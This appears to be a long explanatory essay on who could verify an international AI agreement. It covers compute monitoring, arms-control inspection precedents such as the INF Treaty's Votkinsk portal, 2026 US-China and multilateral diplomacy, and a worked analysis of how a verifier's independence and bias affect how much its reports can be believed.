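# Who Verifies an International AI Agreement: States, International Bodies and Third Parties, and How Independent They Are

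## What a verifier of an AI agreement would do, and who has done such work before

Verification is how the parties to an agreement find out whether the others are keeping it. States have practised it for decades in arms control, where inspectors visit missile factories, cameras monitor nuclear plants and satellites photograph places that inspectors cannot enter. Governments and researchers now discuss whether something similar could work for advanced AI. As of December 2026, no binding international agreement on AI has a verifier, so most of the evidence on who could do the job comes from other fields.

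Rival states need a way to check each other's compliance because a state that limits its own AI development while a competitor carries on may put itself at a strategic disadvantage and do little to reduce the shared danger. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that even adversaries have reason to prevent some outcomes, such as AI that makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build or AI that escapes human control. Each may still refuse to hold back unless it can see that the other does too. Cooperation may also be unnecessary. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a survey of possible methods, notes that the United States might instead preserve its lead through export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights, the numbers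 that make up a trained model. The survey does not address enforcement, and it assumes substantial political will for an agreement, which the diplomacy of 2026 only partly supports.

### What an agreement might limit, and why proposals start with chips

An agreement could regulate what developers build, how they test it or what they use it for. Baker and colleagues give the example of a rule on frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Developers would have to test how far each new model helps people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and deal with any unmanageable risk before releasing the model widely. Other rules might cap the amount of computation that goes into a model, or restrict military uses. Much of the checking would be the same in every case, because the verifier has to establish which models, data and code the developer used before it can test them. Confirming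 compliance would not show that the rule serves its purpose, since a model might stay within a computation limit and still be dangerous.

Most proposals begin with compute, meaning the specialised chips that train and run AI models and the amount of calculation done on them. A training run is the long computation that produces a model, and Baker and colleagues are concerned with runs that occupy thousands of chips for months. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an American defence and strategy publication, explains why activity on this scale is suited to monitoring. A large cluster of chips is an industrial installation that draws power, needs cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated semiconductor supply chain. Once outsiders have identified the building, an agreement could compel its operator to produce logs of what the chips did. Rules aimed at this scale also leave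 smaller users of AI alone.

The article places such clusters between missile silos and fermenters, two cases that the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have compared. A missile silo is large and stays where it is, and few other things look like it. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the plant around it may hold commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. A data centre full of AI chips is easy to see, like a silo, but the same chips may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, utilisation figures, network traffic and details of the workload. The monitor could also learn from these how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which sites support national-security work.

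### The verifier, the prover and four separate jobs

The prover is the state or company that must show it is complying, and the verifier gathers and assesses the evidence. In AI there are usually provers at two levels, since a government would sign the agreement while private companies operate many of the chips. The government would have to bind those companies by domestic law before it could prove much to a foreign partner.

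Checking an agreement and acting on the result involves four jobs: collecting evidence, analysing it, judging whether it shows a violation, and responding. One body can do all four, but treaties often divide them, and a body that everyone trusts to collect evidence may have no authority to judge whether there was a violation.

The verifier has to collect evidence about both the activity the prover declares and any it does not. For declared activity, Baker and colleagues explain, the verifier must confirm that models and their outputs were produced as the developer claims, and that the reported test results are true. For undeclared activity, it must account for the use of every known AI data centre and check that nobody has a hidden one, or a large scattered collection of chips that could do the same work. Inspectors at known facilities are little help in finding hidden ones, so that search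 falls more naturally to intelligence agencies or whistleblowers. The RAND paper lists both among its six sources of evidence. The other four are interviews with staff, security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use. Sources that rely on people could be used with little preparation, but it is unclear how well they would work. According to the paper, cheats are likely to find ways around the chip features and external devices until engineers make substantial progress on them.

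Analysis turns logs, images or instrument readings into a finding with some margin of doubt. Someone then has to decide whether that doubt is tolerable, and the War on the Rocks article uses the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963 to show how political that decision can be. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three on-site inspections a year, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections offered assurance because seismology could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also created opportunities for espionage. Both numbers were based on how much uncertainty each government would accept, and no technical expert had derived either one. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they never reached a comprehensive ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that needed intrusive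 checking.

A verifier may also never observe the violation itself because the prover refuses access. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can define this refusal as a breach of procedure, and that other parties can presume it hides something worse, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. The response, which might range from a protest to withdrawal from the agreement, is a further step. The RAND paper urges caution over any monitoring mechanism that can also be used for enforcement, and suggests that several parties should have to approve that use.

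### A rule between the United States and China

The War on the Rocks article uses a hypothetical agreement to show how different parties could do these jobs. The United States and China agree that their developers must declare in advance any training run above a set quantity of computation on covered chips. Both prohibit runs above that threshold that are undeclared or that monitors cannot follow. The rule is meant to give each government time to prepare for a leap in the other's capabilities, and it does not limit what either country may build.

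Suppose a laboratory in one of the two countries plans a run above the threshold. National law requires the laboratory, and any cloud provider or cluster operator it uses, to keep tamper-evident records, in which any later alteration can be detected. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives narrowly specified reports of chip use and compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring. If the evidence suggests noncompliance, such as weeks of activity on a block of chips that the reports don't account for, the secretariat requests managed access, a visit on terms that let the host shield unrelated secrets. The two governments have agreed in advance what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. Companies generate most of the evidence and the secretariat analyses it, but the governments make the final judgement and decide how to respond.

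To catch cheating, a verifier would have to find secret clusters and add up the compute used across firms and countries, since a developer could split one training run into pieces that may each fall below the threshold. Better algorithms cause trouble even when no one cheats, because they let a given amount of compute yield more capability. A fully compliant run may then produce the capabilities the threshold was meant to catch.

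The article also calls for the monitoring to be filterable. The inspected side should be able to confirm what the monitors collected, kept and disclosed, and the answer to the compliance question should be separable from the secrets around it. The article acknowledges that it is conjecture whether anyone can build such a system to withstand a determined state.

The example can prove only a limited amount, because the bargain makes sense only if both governments value warning more than concealment. A government that believed a small lead would give it a lasting and decisive advantage would have little reason to join. The example also simplifies by including only two countries, since a working agreement would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

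### Who has inspected whom since 1959

States have written verification into enough agreements that researchers have been able to count who was given the task. In April 2026, the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden held a two-day research sprint where about 60 arms-control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students worked with its database of arms-control agreements. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) and *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describe the results. Both cover 99 compliance mechanisms from 1959 to 2015, although the first attributes them to 31 agreements and the second to 33.

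The database distinguishes three arrangements. In a party-on-party arrangement, the states inspect one another. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 worked this way. American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. A treaty can also create its own inspecting body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Or it can give the work to an existing body, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and now carries out around 3,000 verification activities a year.

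| | States inspect one another | An institution inspects | All mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral agreements | 58 | 3 | 61 |
| Multilateral agreements | 20 | 18 | 38 |
| Total | 78 | 21 | 99 |

In bilateral agreements, 95% of mechanisms were party-on-party. In multilateral agreements, 53% were party-on-party, 26% used a body that the treaty had created and 21% used an existing outside body. Andersson Sundén and colleagues explain the difference partly by logistics. Two states have one relationship to manage, but twenty states inspecting one another would have 190, and a common secretariat removes most of that work. They add that a neutral secretariat's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. That may well be true, but the counts can't confirm it, because they cover only who was assigned to inspect, not whether anyone believed the results.

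Challenge inspections are short-notice inspections made because a party suspects a violation. Institutional bodies were the verifiers in 9 of the 13 challenge verifications in the data, although they account for only 21 of the 99 mechanisms overall. Chennery and colleagues infer from this that institutional credibility matters most when relations are adversarial. In their data, however, challenge provisions cluster in multilateral agreements, where most of the institutional bodies are also found, so the pattern may reflect the number of parties more than a preference for neutral inspectors in a dispute. The database also appears to record mechanisms in agreements rather than visits. If so, the 13 cases are little evidence of how often challenge inspections took place. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections have tended to go unused when a great power backed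 the suspected violator.

The sprint also found differences in method. Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as the IAEA's cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting one another, and they had access to wider areas. States inspecting one another looked more closely at particular items. All ten clauses forbidding interference with national technical means (a state's own satellites and sensors) and all seven bans on concealment were in bilateral treaties.

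These findings come from a two-day exercise, and a treaty with many separate provisions counts for more in them than a treaty with one. The difference between bilateral and multilateral agreements is large enough that modest coding errors would not erase it, but finer comparisons rest on a handful of cases. Judging by the record, mutual inspection would be the usual choice for the American-Chinese rule on training runs, and a joint secretariat would be unusual. The record favors neither option as clearly once other countries that host chips have to join.

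Arms control is also an imperfect guide to AI, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge. A chemical inspector can check whether a banned substance such as sarin is present, but an AI inspector may have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, using evidence from chips that also train medical models. Procedures that the OPCW adopted in 1997 still largely hold, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. Staffing would also be harder, because inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

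### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

The two governments in the example have talked about AI on and off since 2023, with little result. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American delegation travelled to Switzerland in 2024 with high hopes, but the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the paper that Beijing tends to see any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) recounts that official dialogue on AI then lapsed for two years, until Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026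 to start a new one.

That dialogue gained a name and a channel for reporting AI incidents at a summit in Washington in September 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that both governments had confirmed the channel, but reported no major breakthroughs. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) wrote that it remained unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. (The White House prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".) Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two would then need a common threshold for notification, and probably dedicated technical staff. Even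 if the channel worked, it would pass on only what each government chose to disclose and would give the other no way to check it. But domestic reporting duties like those Triolo described would provide part of what a rule on training runs requires.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Before the trip, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue's aims included shared practices for testing advanced models and a direct line for warnings, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he said afterwards the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks contains that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so a verifier would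 have no agreed text to check conduct against. At a regional summit in the same city, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Other governments have been more willing to use the word "verification". On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), signed by leaders or ministers of 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards and "enable verification". The appeal doesn't specify whether the institution would inspect anything itself or only help others do so. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push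 for tougher AI* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed.

The Paris Declaration followed on 9 November. Its text, published by the Government of the Netherlands as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists verification among the areas that urgently need tangible results. The signatories commit to safety standards overseen by national authorities, with independent third-party evaluation. Developers promise to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. Nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, signed first, together with nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States and China were not among them. By the end of a UN-backed summit in Barbados later that month, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, counted 18 heads of state and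 government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The declaration provides for national authorities and evaluators to check companies, but it assigns no one to check whether signatory governments keep their commitments.

At the Barbados summit the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on member states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risks. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that he wanted safeguards established within a year. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 group of large economies, which Britain will chair in 2027. One of its four proposed guardrails is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's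 *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Here too, the experts would be examining companies. Burnham wants leaders to sign at a summit in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which also notes that Trump had dismissed international guardrails two months earlier. The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact would need the support of governments that have stayed outside the Finnish-Norwegian appeal and the Paris text.

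The most recent initiative, the Dumfries House Principles, is less demanding. King Charles III launched the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December before executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. They assign developers and deployers a share of responsibility for foreseeable harms, but their backers do not intend them to shape a future regulatory system, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Burnham plans to present the British ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida later in December. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal session on responsible AI on 15 December, which Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* describes as preparation for a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027.

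## What independence means and when it makes a report believable

Independence means freedom from control by those with a stake in the finding. A claim of independence is incomplete unless it names the party and the kind of control. For example, an inspector may have no obligations to the company under inspection but still need a visa from its government. More parties might want to influence the verifier of an agreement between states than the independent evaluators that governments called for in 2026, which would examine companies.

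*The independence of regulatory authorities* defines an independent body as one that forms its own preferences and can act on them without outside constraint. Inspectors who reach their own view of a computing cluster but need permission to publish it meet only the first condition. On this account, independence is also a matter of degree, so the practical question is which verifiers are more independent than others.

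### Independent from whom, and in what respect

Under the American-Chinese rule on training runs, the joint secretariat could come under the control of the prover, the rival state that relies on the result, the funder or the host country. Each government would have several of these roles. China is the prover when inspectors examine a Chinese cluster and the rival when they examine an American one, and both governments would presumably fund the secretariat. Laboratories and cloud companies are also provers, and their interests may differ from their government's.

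A body protected from one party may still be exposed to another. *Horizontal Accountability in Intergovernmental Organizations* (2008) examines the offices that many international organisations set up to oversee their own conduct. Scandals such as the one over the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program revealed that these offices were not independent of the top administrators they oversaw. States and officials had deliberately weakened the offices.

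The legal mandate determines what a verifier may do without asking permission. If the secretariat needs both governments' consent for every visit, the prover can block any visit, however honest the inspectors are. Host countries also affect independence. *Extending Autonomy* (2021) treats immunity from lawsuits as a form of autonomy and finds that governments tend to grant it only within their own territory. A secretariat could therefore be immune in the country where it has its offices but not in a country where it inspects.

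Whoever can withhold a verifier's funding, or choose which verifier receives it, has control over the verifier. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), which is about bodies that would check AI companies, proposes separating the job of collecting funds from the job of selecting and paying evaluators, so that companies could pay for evaluation without choosing their evaluator. In a field experiment in India, pollution auditors reported more truthfully under a similar change. Governments can also influence a verifier through its staff, even when its budget is secure, because an official on loan from a ministry may hope to return to a good post there. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, in either direction. It also recommends standard terms of engagement,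 so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor.

Access to evidence is harder to secure by contract. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) says that AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models, but that auditors with more data or computing power of their own may still manage some important audits. A verifier that sees only what the prover selects depends on the prover, even if someone else pays its staff. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an audit's independence separately on the parties, the technical base that auditor and audited may share, and the evidence. As an example of a gap, it cites a 2025 international standard on who may certify the management of AI systems, which covers impartiality between the parties but not the other two. An audit scores poorly on evidence if it relies on records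 that the prover keeps and can still alter, even if an outsider reads them.

Finally, independence depends on the freedom to publish findings. A secretariat that needs a violator's approval to announce the violation has very little meaningful independence.

### Neutrality, competence and secrecy

Neutrality means having no stake in which way the finding goes. A campaign group that wants to stop all advanced AI and is funded by small donations could be independent of governments and laboratories, but it would not be neutral, because each violation it reported would help its cause. It might also have no engineers and publish everything it received. A junior clerk in the ministry that runs a cluster may be neutral, with no interest in what an inspection finds, but is not independent, because a superior can rewrite the clerk's report. Being neutral also doesn't mean that the clerk understands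 computing or will keep information confidential.

Competence means being able to get the right answer. The engineers who built a cluster understand it better than any visitor, but they work for the prover and may own shares that would lose value if a violation became public. Posting all their data online would not make them less competent. Secrecy means protecting any information that the verifier doesn't have to reveal to establish whether the prover complied. A law firm that stores a laboratory's records might keep them perfectly secret even if it depended on the laboratory for fees, hoped for a finding of compliance and understood nothing about chips.

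A good verifier would need some of each quality, but securing one can damage another. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that auditors give full reports to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. This protects secrets with little damage to the other qualities if the auditor chooses what to remove, but a company that makes that choice regains some control over the finding.

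### How political scientists measure independence

Political scientists have tried to measure the independence of international organisations, though not of inspectorates specifically. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) quotes Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's definition of independence as authority to act "with a degree of autonomy, and often with neutrality". The word "often" means that a body could take sides and still count as independent.

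Haftel and Thompson (2006), in *The Independence of International Organizations*, observed that scholars routinely assumed international organizations had some independence from states without defining or measuring it. They listed design features that make an institution independent, wrote rules for coding each one, and applied them to a set of regional integration arrangements. They then used regression analysis to test explanations of why some arrangements were more independent than others. Gehring (2023), in *International Organizations as Group Actors*, describes the measure as having six indicators. Four concern the activities of institutional agents such as secretariats. The other two concern decisions by the member states: whether they vote instead of requiring unanimity, and whether subsidiary bodies can decide matters without the highest-level representatives.

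The measure therefore captures how independent the rules make a secretariat from the member states as a group. A secretariat could score well and still rely on one large contributor, or see only the evidence that a prover hands over. The sample also came from regional economic cooperation, where members do not usually suspect each other of hiding a strategic programme.

Hooghe and Marks later divided the authority of international organisations along similar lines. States delegate when they hand powers to an independent body such as a secretariat, and they pool authority when they agree to accept collective decisions even when outvoted. Across 72 organisations in 2010, delegation and pooling were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.02. The International Maritime Organization had extensive pooling but a staff with little power of its own, while the Andean Community, a South American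 trade bloc, had a strong secretariat but its members kept their vetoes.

This distinction matters a good deal for an agreement between two countries, because a majority of two is both of them. Voting therefore cannot free a joint American-Chinese secretariat from either government's veto, and its independence would have to come mostly from delegated powers. Gehring suggests that rules and procedures can also give some independence even to a body dominated by its members. Expert committees may reach conclusions that differ from the governments' combined views, and criteria that governments fix in advance can limit later bargaining. For example, if the two governments had agreed beforehand how many weeks of unexplained chip activity count as evidence of a violation, their delegates would have less room to haggle over a particular case.

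### What bias does to a report

Suppose the United States relies on a verifier to find out whether a Chinese operator has carried out an undeclared training run. Before any inspection, American officials put the chance of a violation at 20%. The verifier detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports one in 5% of cases where none occurred. These figures are invented, and swapping the countries would not change the calculation.

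Out of 1,000 such cases, 200 involve a violation. The verifier detects 180 of these and misses 20. In the 800 cases without a violation, it makes 40 false accusations and gives 760 correct all-clears. It therefore gives 780 all-clears, of which 20 are wrong, so the chance of a violation after an all-clear is 20/780, or 2.6%. It makes 220 accusations, of which 180 are right, so the chance of a violation after an accusation is 180/220, or 82%.

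If the Chinese government captures the verifier and buries half of its adverse findings, regardless of whether they are correct, 110 of the 220 accusations remain, and 90 of those are correct. The chance of a violation after an accusation is still 82% (90/110). The 110 buried findings become all-clears, bringing the total to 890. Of these, 110 are wrong, because the verifier missed 20 violations and another 90 were buried. The chance of a violation after an all-clear is therefore 12%.

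A hostile verifier, by contrast, wants China to look guilty and turns half of its 780 all-clears into accusations. The 390 all-clears that remain include 10 missed violations, so the chance of a violation after an all-clear is still 2.6%. Accusations rise to 610, but only 190 of them are right, so the chance of a violation after an accusation falls to 31%.

| Verifier | Accusations (correct) | Chance of a violation after an accusation | All-clears (wrong) | Chance of a violation after an all-clear |
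|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | 220 (180) | 82% | 780 (20) | 2.6% |
| Captured by the prover | 110 (90) | 82% | 890 (110) | 12% |
| Hostile to the prover | 610 (190) | 31% | 390 (10) | 2.6% |

Bias makes a report less informative only if it is the kind of report the biased party wants. A report is informative to the extent that it is more likely under a violation than under compliance, or the reverse. An unbiased verifier is 18 times as likely to make an accusation when there is a violation as when there is none (90% against 5%). A captured verifier that buries half its accusations makes them 45% and 2.5% of the time, so the ratio is still 18. But its all-clears become less informative because it also gives them in the cases it buries. They are less than twice as likely under compliance as under a violation, compared with 9.5 times for an unbiased verifier.

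The result holds only if findings are suppressed without regard to whether they are correct. A clever prover might suppress 110 correct findings and let the 40 false alarms through, knowing that it can refute them later. The remaining accusations would then be right only 64% of the time. American officials also have to know about the bias. If they think a captured verifier is unbiased, they will believe that its all-clear leaves a 2.6% risk when the real figure is 12%.

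The bias may be impossible to detect from the reports alone. An honest verifier that detected 45% of violations and raised false alarms in 2.5% of compliant cases would produce the same pattern as the captured one. But better instruments would help the honest verifier and do little for the captured one. This is a practical reason to examine who controls a verifier as well as its record.

### Biased advisers and biased mediators

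Political scientists have applied the same reasoning to advice. In *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), Calvert found that, under some reasonable conditions, a rational decision maker with imperfect advice benefits from seeking out a source with a known bias. In *When biased advice is a good thing* (1998), Myers applied the idea to foreign policy, arguing that an adviser who recommends something contrary to their own bias alerts the leader to a danger more clearly than a neutral adviser could. Likewise, an all-clear on China is more convincing from a verifier hostile to China than from a neutral one.

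Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, turned Calvert's problem into a game. A policymaker is considering a project of uncertain value. In a simple case, the value is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the policymaker already leans towards the project by 0.2. The adviser knows the value, has a leaning of their own, and can only recommend for or against. An adviser whose leaning is below −0.6 opposes the project so strongly that the policymaker ignores a negative recommendation and goes ahead. The most useful adviser also leans towards the project by exactly 0.2, because their recommendation changes at the point where the policymaker's own decision should change. If the policymaker must also persuade a sceptical parliament, it is better to choose an adviser who shares some of the parliament's doubts.

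Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, concluded that a mediator who cares only about avoiding war cannot give believable advice in an international dispute. One side has to decide how much to demand without knowing whether its opponent would rather fight than concede. A mediator with some information about the opponent can advise that side. But if the mediator only wants to avoid war, the safest message is always that the opponent will fight, because that lowers the demand. The side can work this out, so it learns nothing from the advice.

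In a numerical example from the working-paper version of Kydd (2002), the mediator's information is right 60% of the time. If that information suggests the opponent will probably not fight, Kydd's formulas imply that the mediator expects a 20% chance of war after reporting this truthfully and about 3% after lying. The mediator will tell the truth only if they care about the advised side's outcome roughly 0.8 to 1.4 times as much as that side does. A mediator who cares less will lie to keep the peace, and one who cares more will encourage demands that even the advised side would think reckless.

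Kydd illustrates this with two envoys. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told Argentina's rulers that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. Haig was right, but he sympathised with Britain, and General Galtieri did not believe him. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin persuaded the Serbian leader, Slobodan Milosevic, to accept terms from NATO. Russia was close to Serbia, so its warning of a ground invasion was credible. The comparison is suggestive at best, because NATO was already bombing Serbia while Chernomyrdin negotiated, whereas Britain had at first only sent a fleet.

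Kydd's "unbiased" mediator has no preference between the two sides but strongly prefers peace, so it has a stake in what it tells them. A treaty secretariat might similarly favour neither Washington nor Beijing but want the agreement to survive, because its budget and jobs depend on it. If announcing a violation might end the agreement, the secretariat has a reason to withhold adverse findings about either country, and its all-clears would then resemble those of the captured verifier.

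Verifiers can probably escape this problem more easily than mediators, because other experts can re-examine preserved chip records, whereas nobody can directly measure a government's willingness to fight. Kydd suggested that a mediator who wants to keep a reputation for truthfulness might be honest when others can check the advice later. An unbiased expert may also be credible when both sides are uncertain about a fact in the outside world. Kydd later found, in *When Can Mediators Build Trust?*, that a mediator biased towards one side is ineffective at building trust between two parties, but that concern for a reputation for honesty can make up for limited bias. Crescenzi, Kadera and colleagues add, in *A Supply Side Theory of Mediation*, that democratic mediators risk more by deceiving because their media are more likely to expose them. In *Culture in the Mediation of International Disputes*,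 Carnevale and Choi argue from laboratory research and anecdotes that a mediator closer to one side can be effective, especially when acting even-handedly.

### Does a verifier have to be independent?

The case for independence can be set out as an argument with five premises:

1. The parties cannot observe compliance well enough on their own, so they need a verifier's report.
2. A report should change a party's beliefs only to the extent that the verifier would probably have reported something else had the facts been different.
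3. Anyone who controls the verifier and has a stake in the finding will sometimes use that control to change reports.
4. The party relying on the report knows this and discounts it.
5. After the discount, the report is too weak to act on.

It would follow that a verifier must be free from the control of everyone with a stake in the finding.

Premise 2 is the logic of the worked example and is hard to dispute. Premise 1 holds for some violations more than others, since a satellite may reveal a large new data centre but not what its chips are computing. Premise 3 is weaker when the verifier has a reputation to lose or others can check the evidence. Premise 5 is too strong, because an accusation is just as credible from a verifier captured by the accused state as from an unbiased one, and so is an all-clear from a verifier hostile to that state. The worked example supports the narrower conclusion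 that the verifier has to be independent of whoever would benefit from the particular report. Washington needs a verifier that Beijing does not control if it is to be reassured about China. If it also wants to convince other countries that China has cheated, the verifier has to be independent of Washington too. A joint secretariat has to serve both purposes for both governments, so it has to be independent of both.

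One objection to even this narrower conclusion is that a stake in the finding can motivate effort. A rival that fears a secret training run will probably search harder than an official with nothing to lose. If the hostile verifier detects 90% of violations and an indifferent neutral one only 60%, with the same 5% rate of false alarms, the chance of a violation after an all-clear is 9.5% for the neutral verifier and 2.6% for the hostile one. The neutral verifier's accusations are still much more reliable, with 75% correct against 31%. Expertise can also compensate for bias. In the model in *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025), a leader may prefer a better-informed but more biased adviser to an aligned one who knows less, until the bias becomes too great. But effort and expertise do not restrain exaggeration, so a motivated verifier is most useful when it has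 to produce evidence that others can inspect.

Independence can also reduce a verifier's access. A prover may open its clusters only to inspectors it can influence, and an independent verifier that sees half as much may detect half as many violations. With detection at 45% and false alarms still at 5%, its reports would be less reliable than the captured verifier's. An all-clear would leave a 12.6% chance of a violation, which is slightly higher, and its accusations would be right 69% of the time instead of 82%. The legal scholars Eric Posner and John Yoo argued similarly that independence makes international courts less effective. Helfer and Slaughter replied in *Why States Create International Tribunals* that states create courts with "constrained independence" to make their promises credible, and keep ways to limit them. An inspectorate could work on similar terms, with a narrow mandate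 and guaranteed access within it. But the agreement has to guarantee this access from the start, because a prover that can renegotiate it after each unwelcome report has regained control over the verifier.

The hardest objection is that rivals may trust only their own people. States in bilateral agreements have usually inspected one another, and one reason is Letterie and Swank's first result, that a government learns most from an adviser who shares its leanings. American inspectors in a Chinese cluster could satisfy Washington without any neutral body. They would have more trouble convincing other governments, which would treat their accusation as coming from a hostile verifier, and Washington might need those governments to cut off a violator's supply of chips. In that situation, Letterie and Swank's second result, on persuading sceptics, favours a verifier whose leanings are closer to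 the audience's. Even an independent verifier may be ignored, though, as when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 despite the UN inspectors' reports.

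## States that verify one another

A government that trusts only its own people can gather evidence about a rival in two ways. It can watch from outside with its own satellites, radars, listening stations and seismic sensors, which treaties call national technical means. Or it can send inspectors into the rival's territory and accept the rival's inspectors in return. The United States and the Soviet Union relied almost entirely on national technical means until 1988, when the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty introduced large-scale on-site inspections.

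### Watching from outside

The phrase "national technical means" first appeared in the SALT I agreements on strategic weapons, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. The wording was vague partly because satellite photography was still officially secret, and American officials worried that mentioning it publicly would disturb Moscow. Analysts could count missile silos and submarines in the photographs, but not the warheads inside a missile. They learned more by intercepting telemetry, the measurements that a missile radios to its engineers during a test. From these signals, each side could work out how much weight the other's new missile could carry, and so roughly how many warheads.

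Two promises protected this monitoring. Each government agreed not to interfere with the other's national technical means, so it could not blind or attack a satellite that was checking compliance. Each also agreed not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification, but neither had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always worked under a roof could continue to do so. The two governments argued for years over whether encrypting telemetry counted as concealment, until the START treaty of 1991 banned most such encryption. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe the non-interference clauses as legalising surveillance, which each side would presumably have carried out anyway.

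A treaty can also require a state to make itself easier to watch. The INF Treaty did this through cooperative measures, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty Message*. For example, up to six times a year the United States could ask the Soviet Union to open the roofs of shelters for the SS-25, a mobile missile the treaty permitted, and leave the missiles in the open for satellites to photograph.

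### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The treaty text published by the Reagan Library (1987) required the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange lists of all such missiles and their launchers as of 1 November 1987, update the lists every six months, and report each missile movement within 48 hours of its completion. A launch canister of a banned type counted as a complete missile unless its owner could satisfy the other side that it was empty.

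Inspectors then checked the declarations. For the first three years, each side could make 20 short-notice inspections a year, and each used all 60, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*. The Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that American teams had made 245 visits of all kinds by June 1989 and Soviet teams 97, probably largely because the Soviet Union had more missiles.

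The factory at Votkinsk needed extra monitoring because it had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and travelled in similar canisters and railcars. The clearest difference was inside the canister, where the SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07. The Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections* describes the negotiators' solution. Up to 30 resident Americans at a time could watch the gates and patrol the perimeter but could not go in. When a railcar big and heavy enough to hold an SS-20 came out, they could weigh, measure and X-ray it to find the missile's length and diameter. Eight times a year they could also have a canister opened and look inside.

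Soviet inspectors had matching rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987. The United States was not building a missile that resembled a banned one, so it offered the plant mainly for reciprocity. The Soviet team inspected outgoing cargo more than 3.68 metres long and 1.02 metres in diameter.

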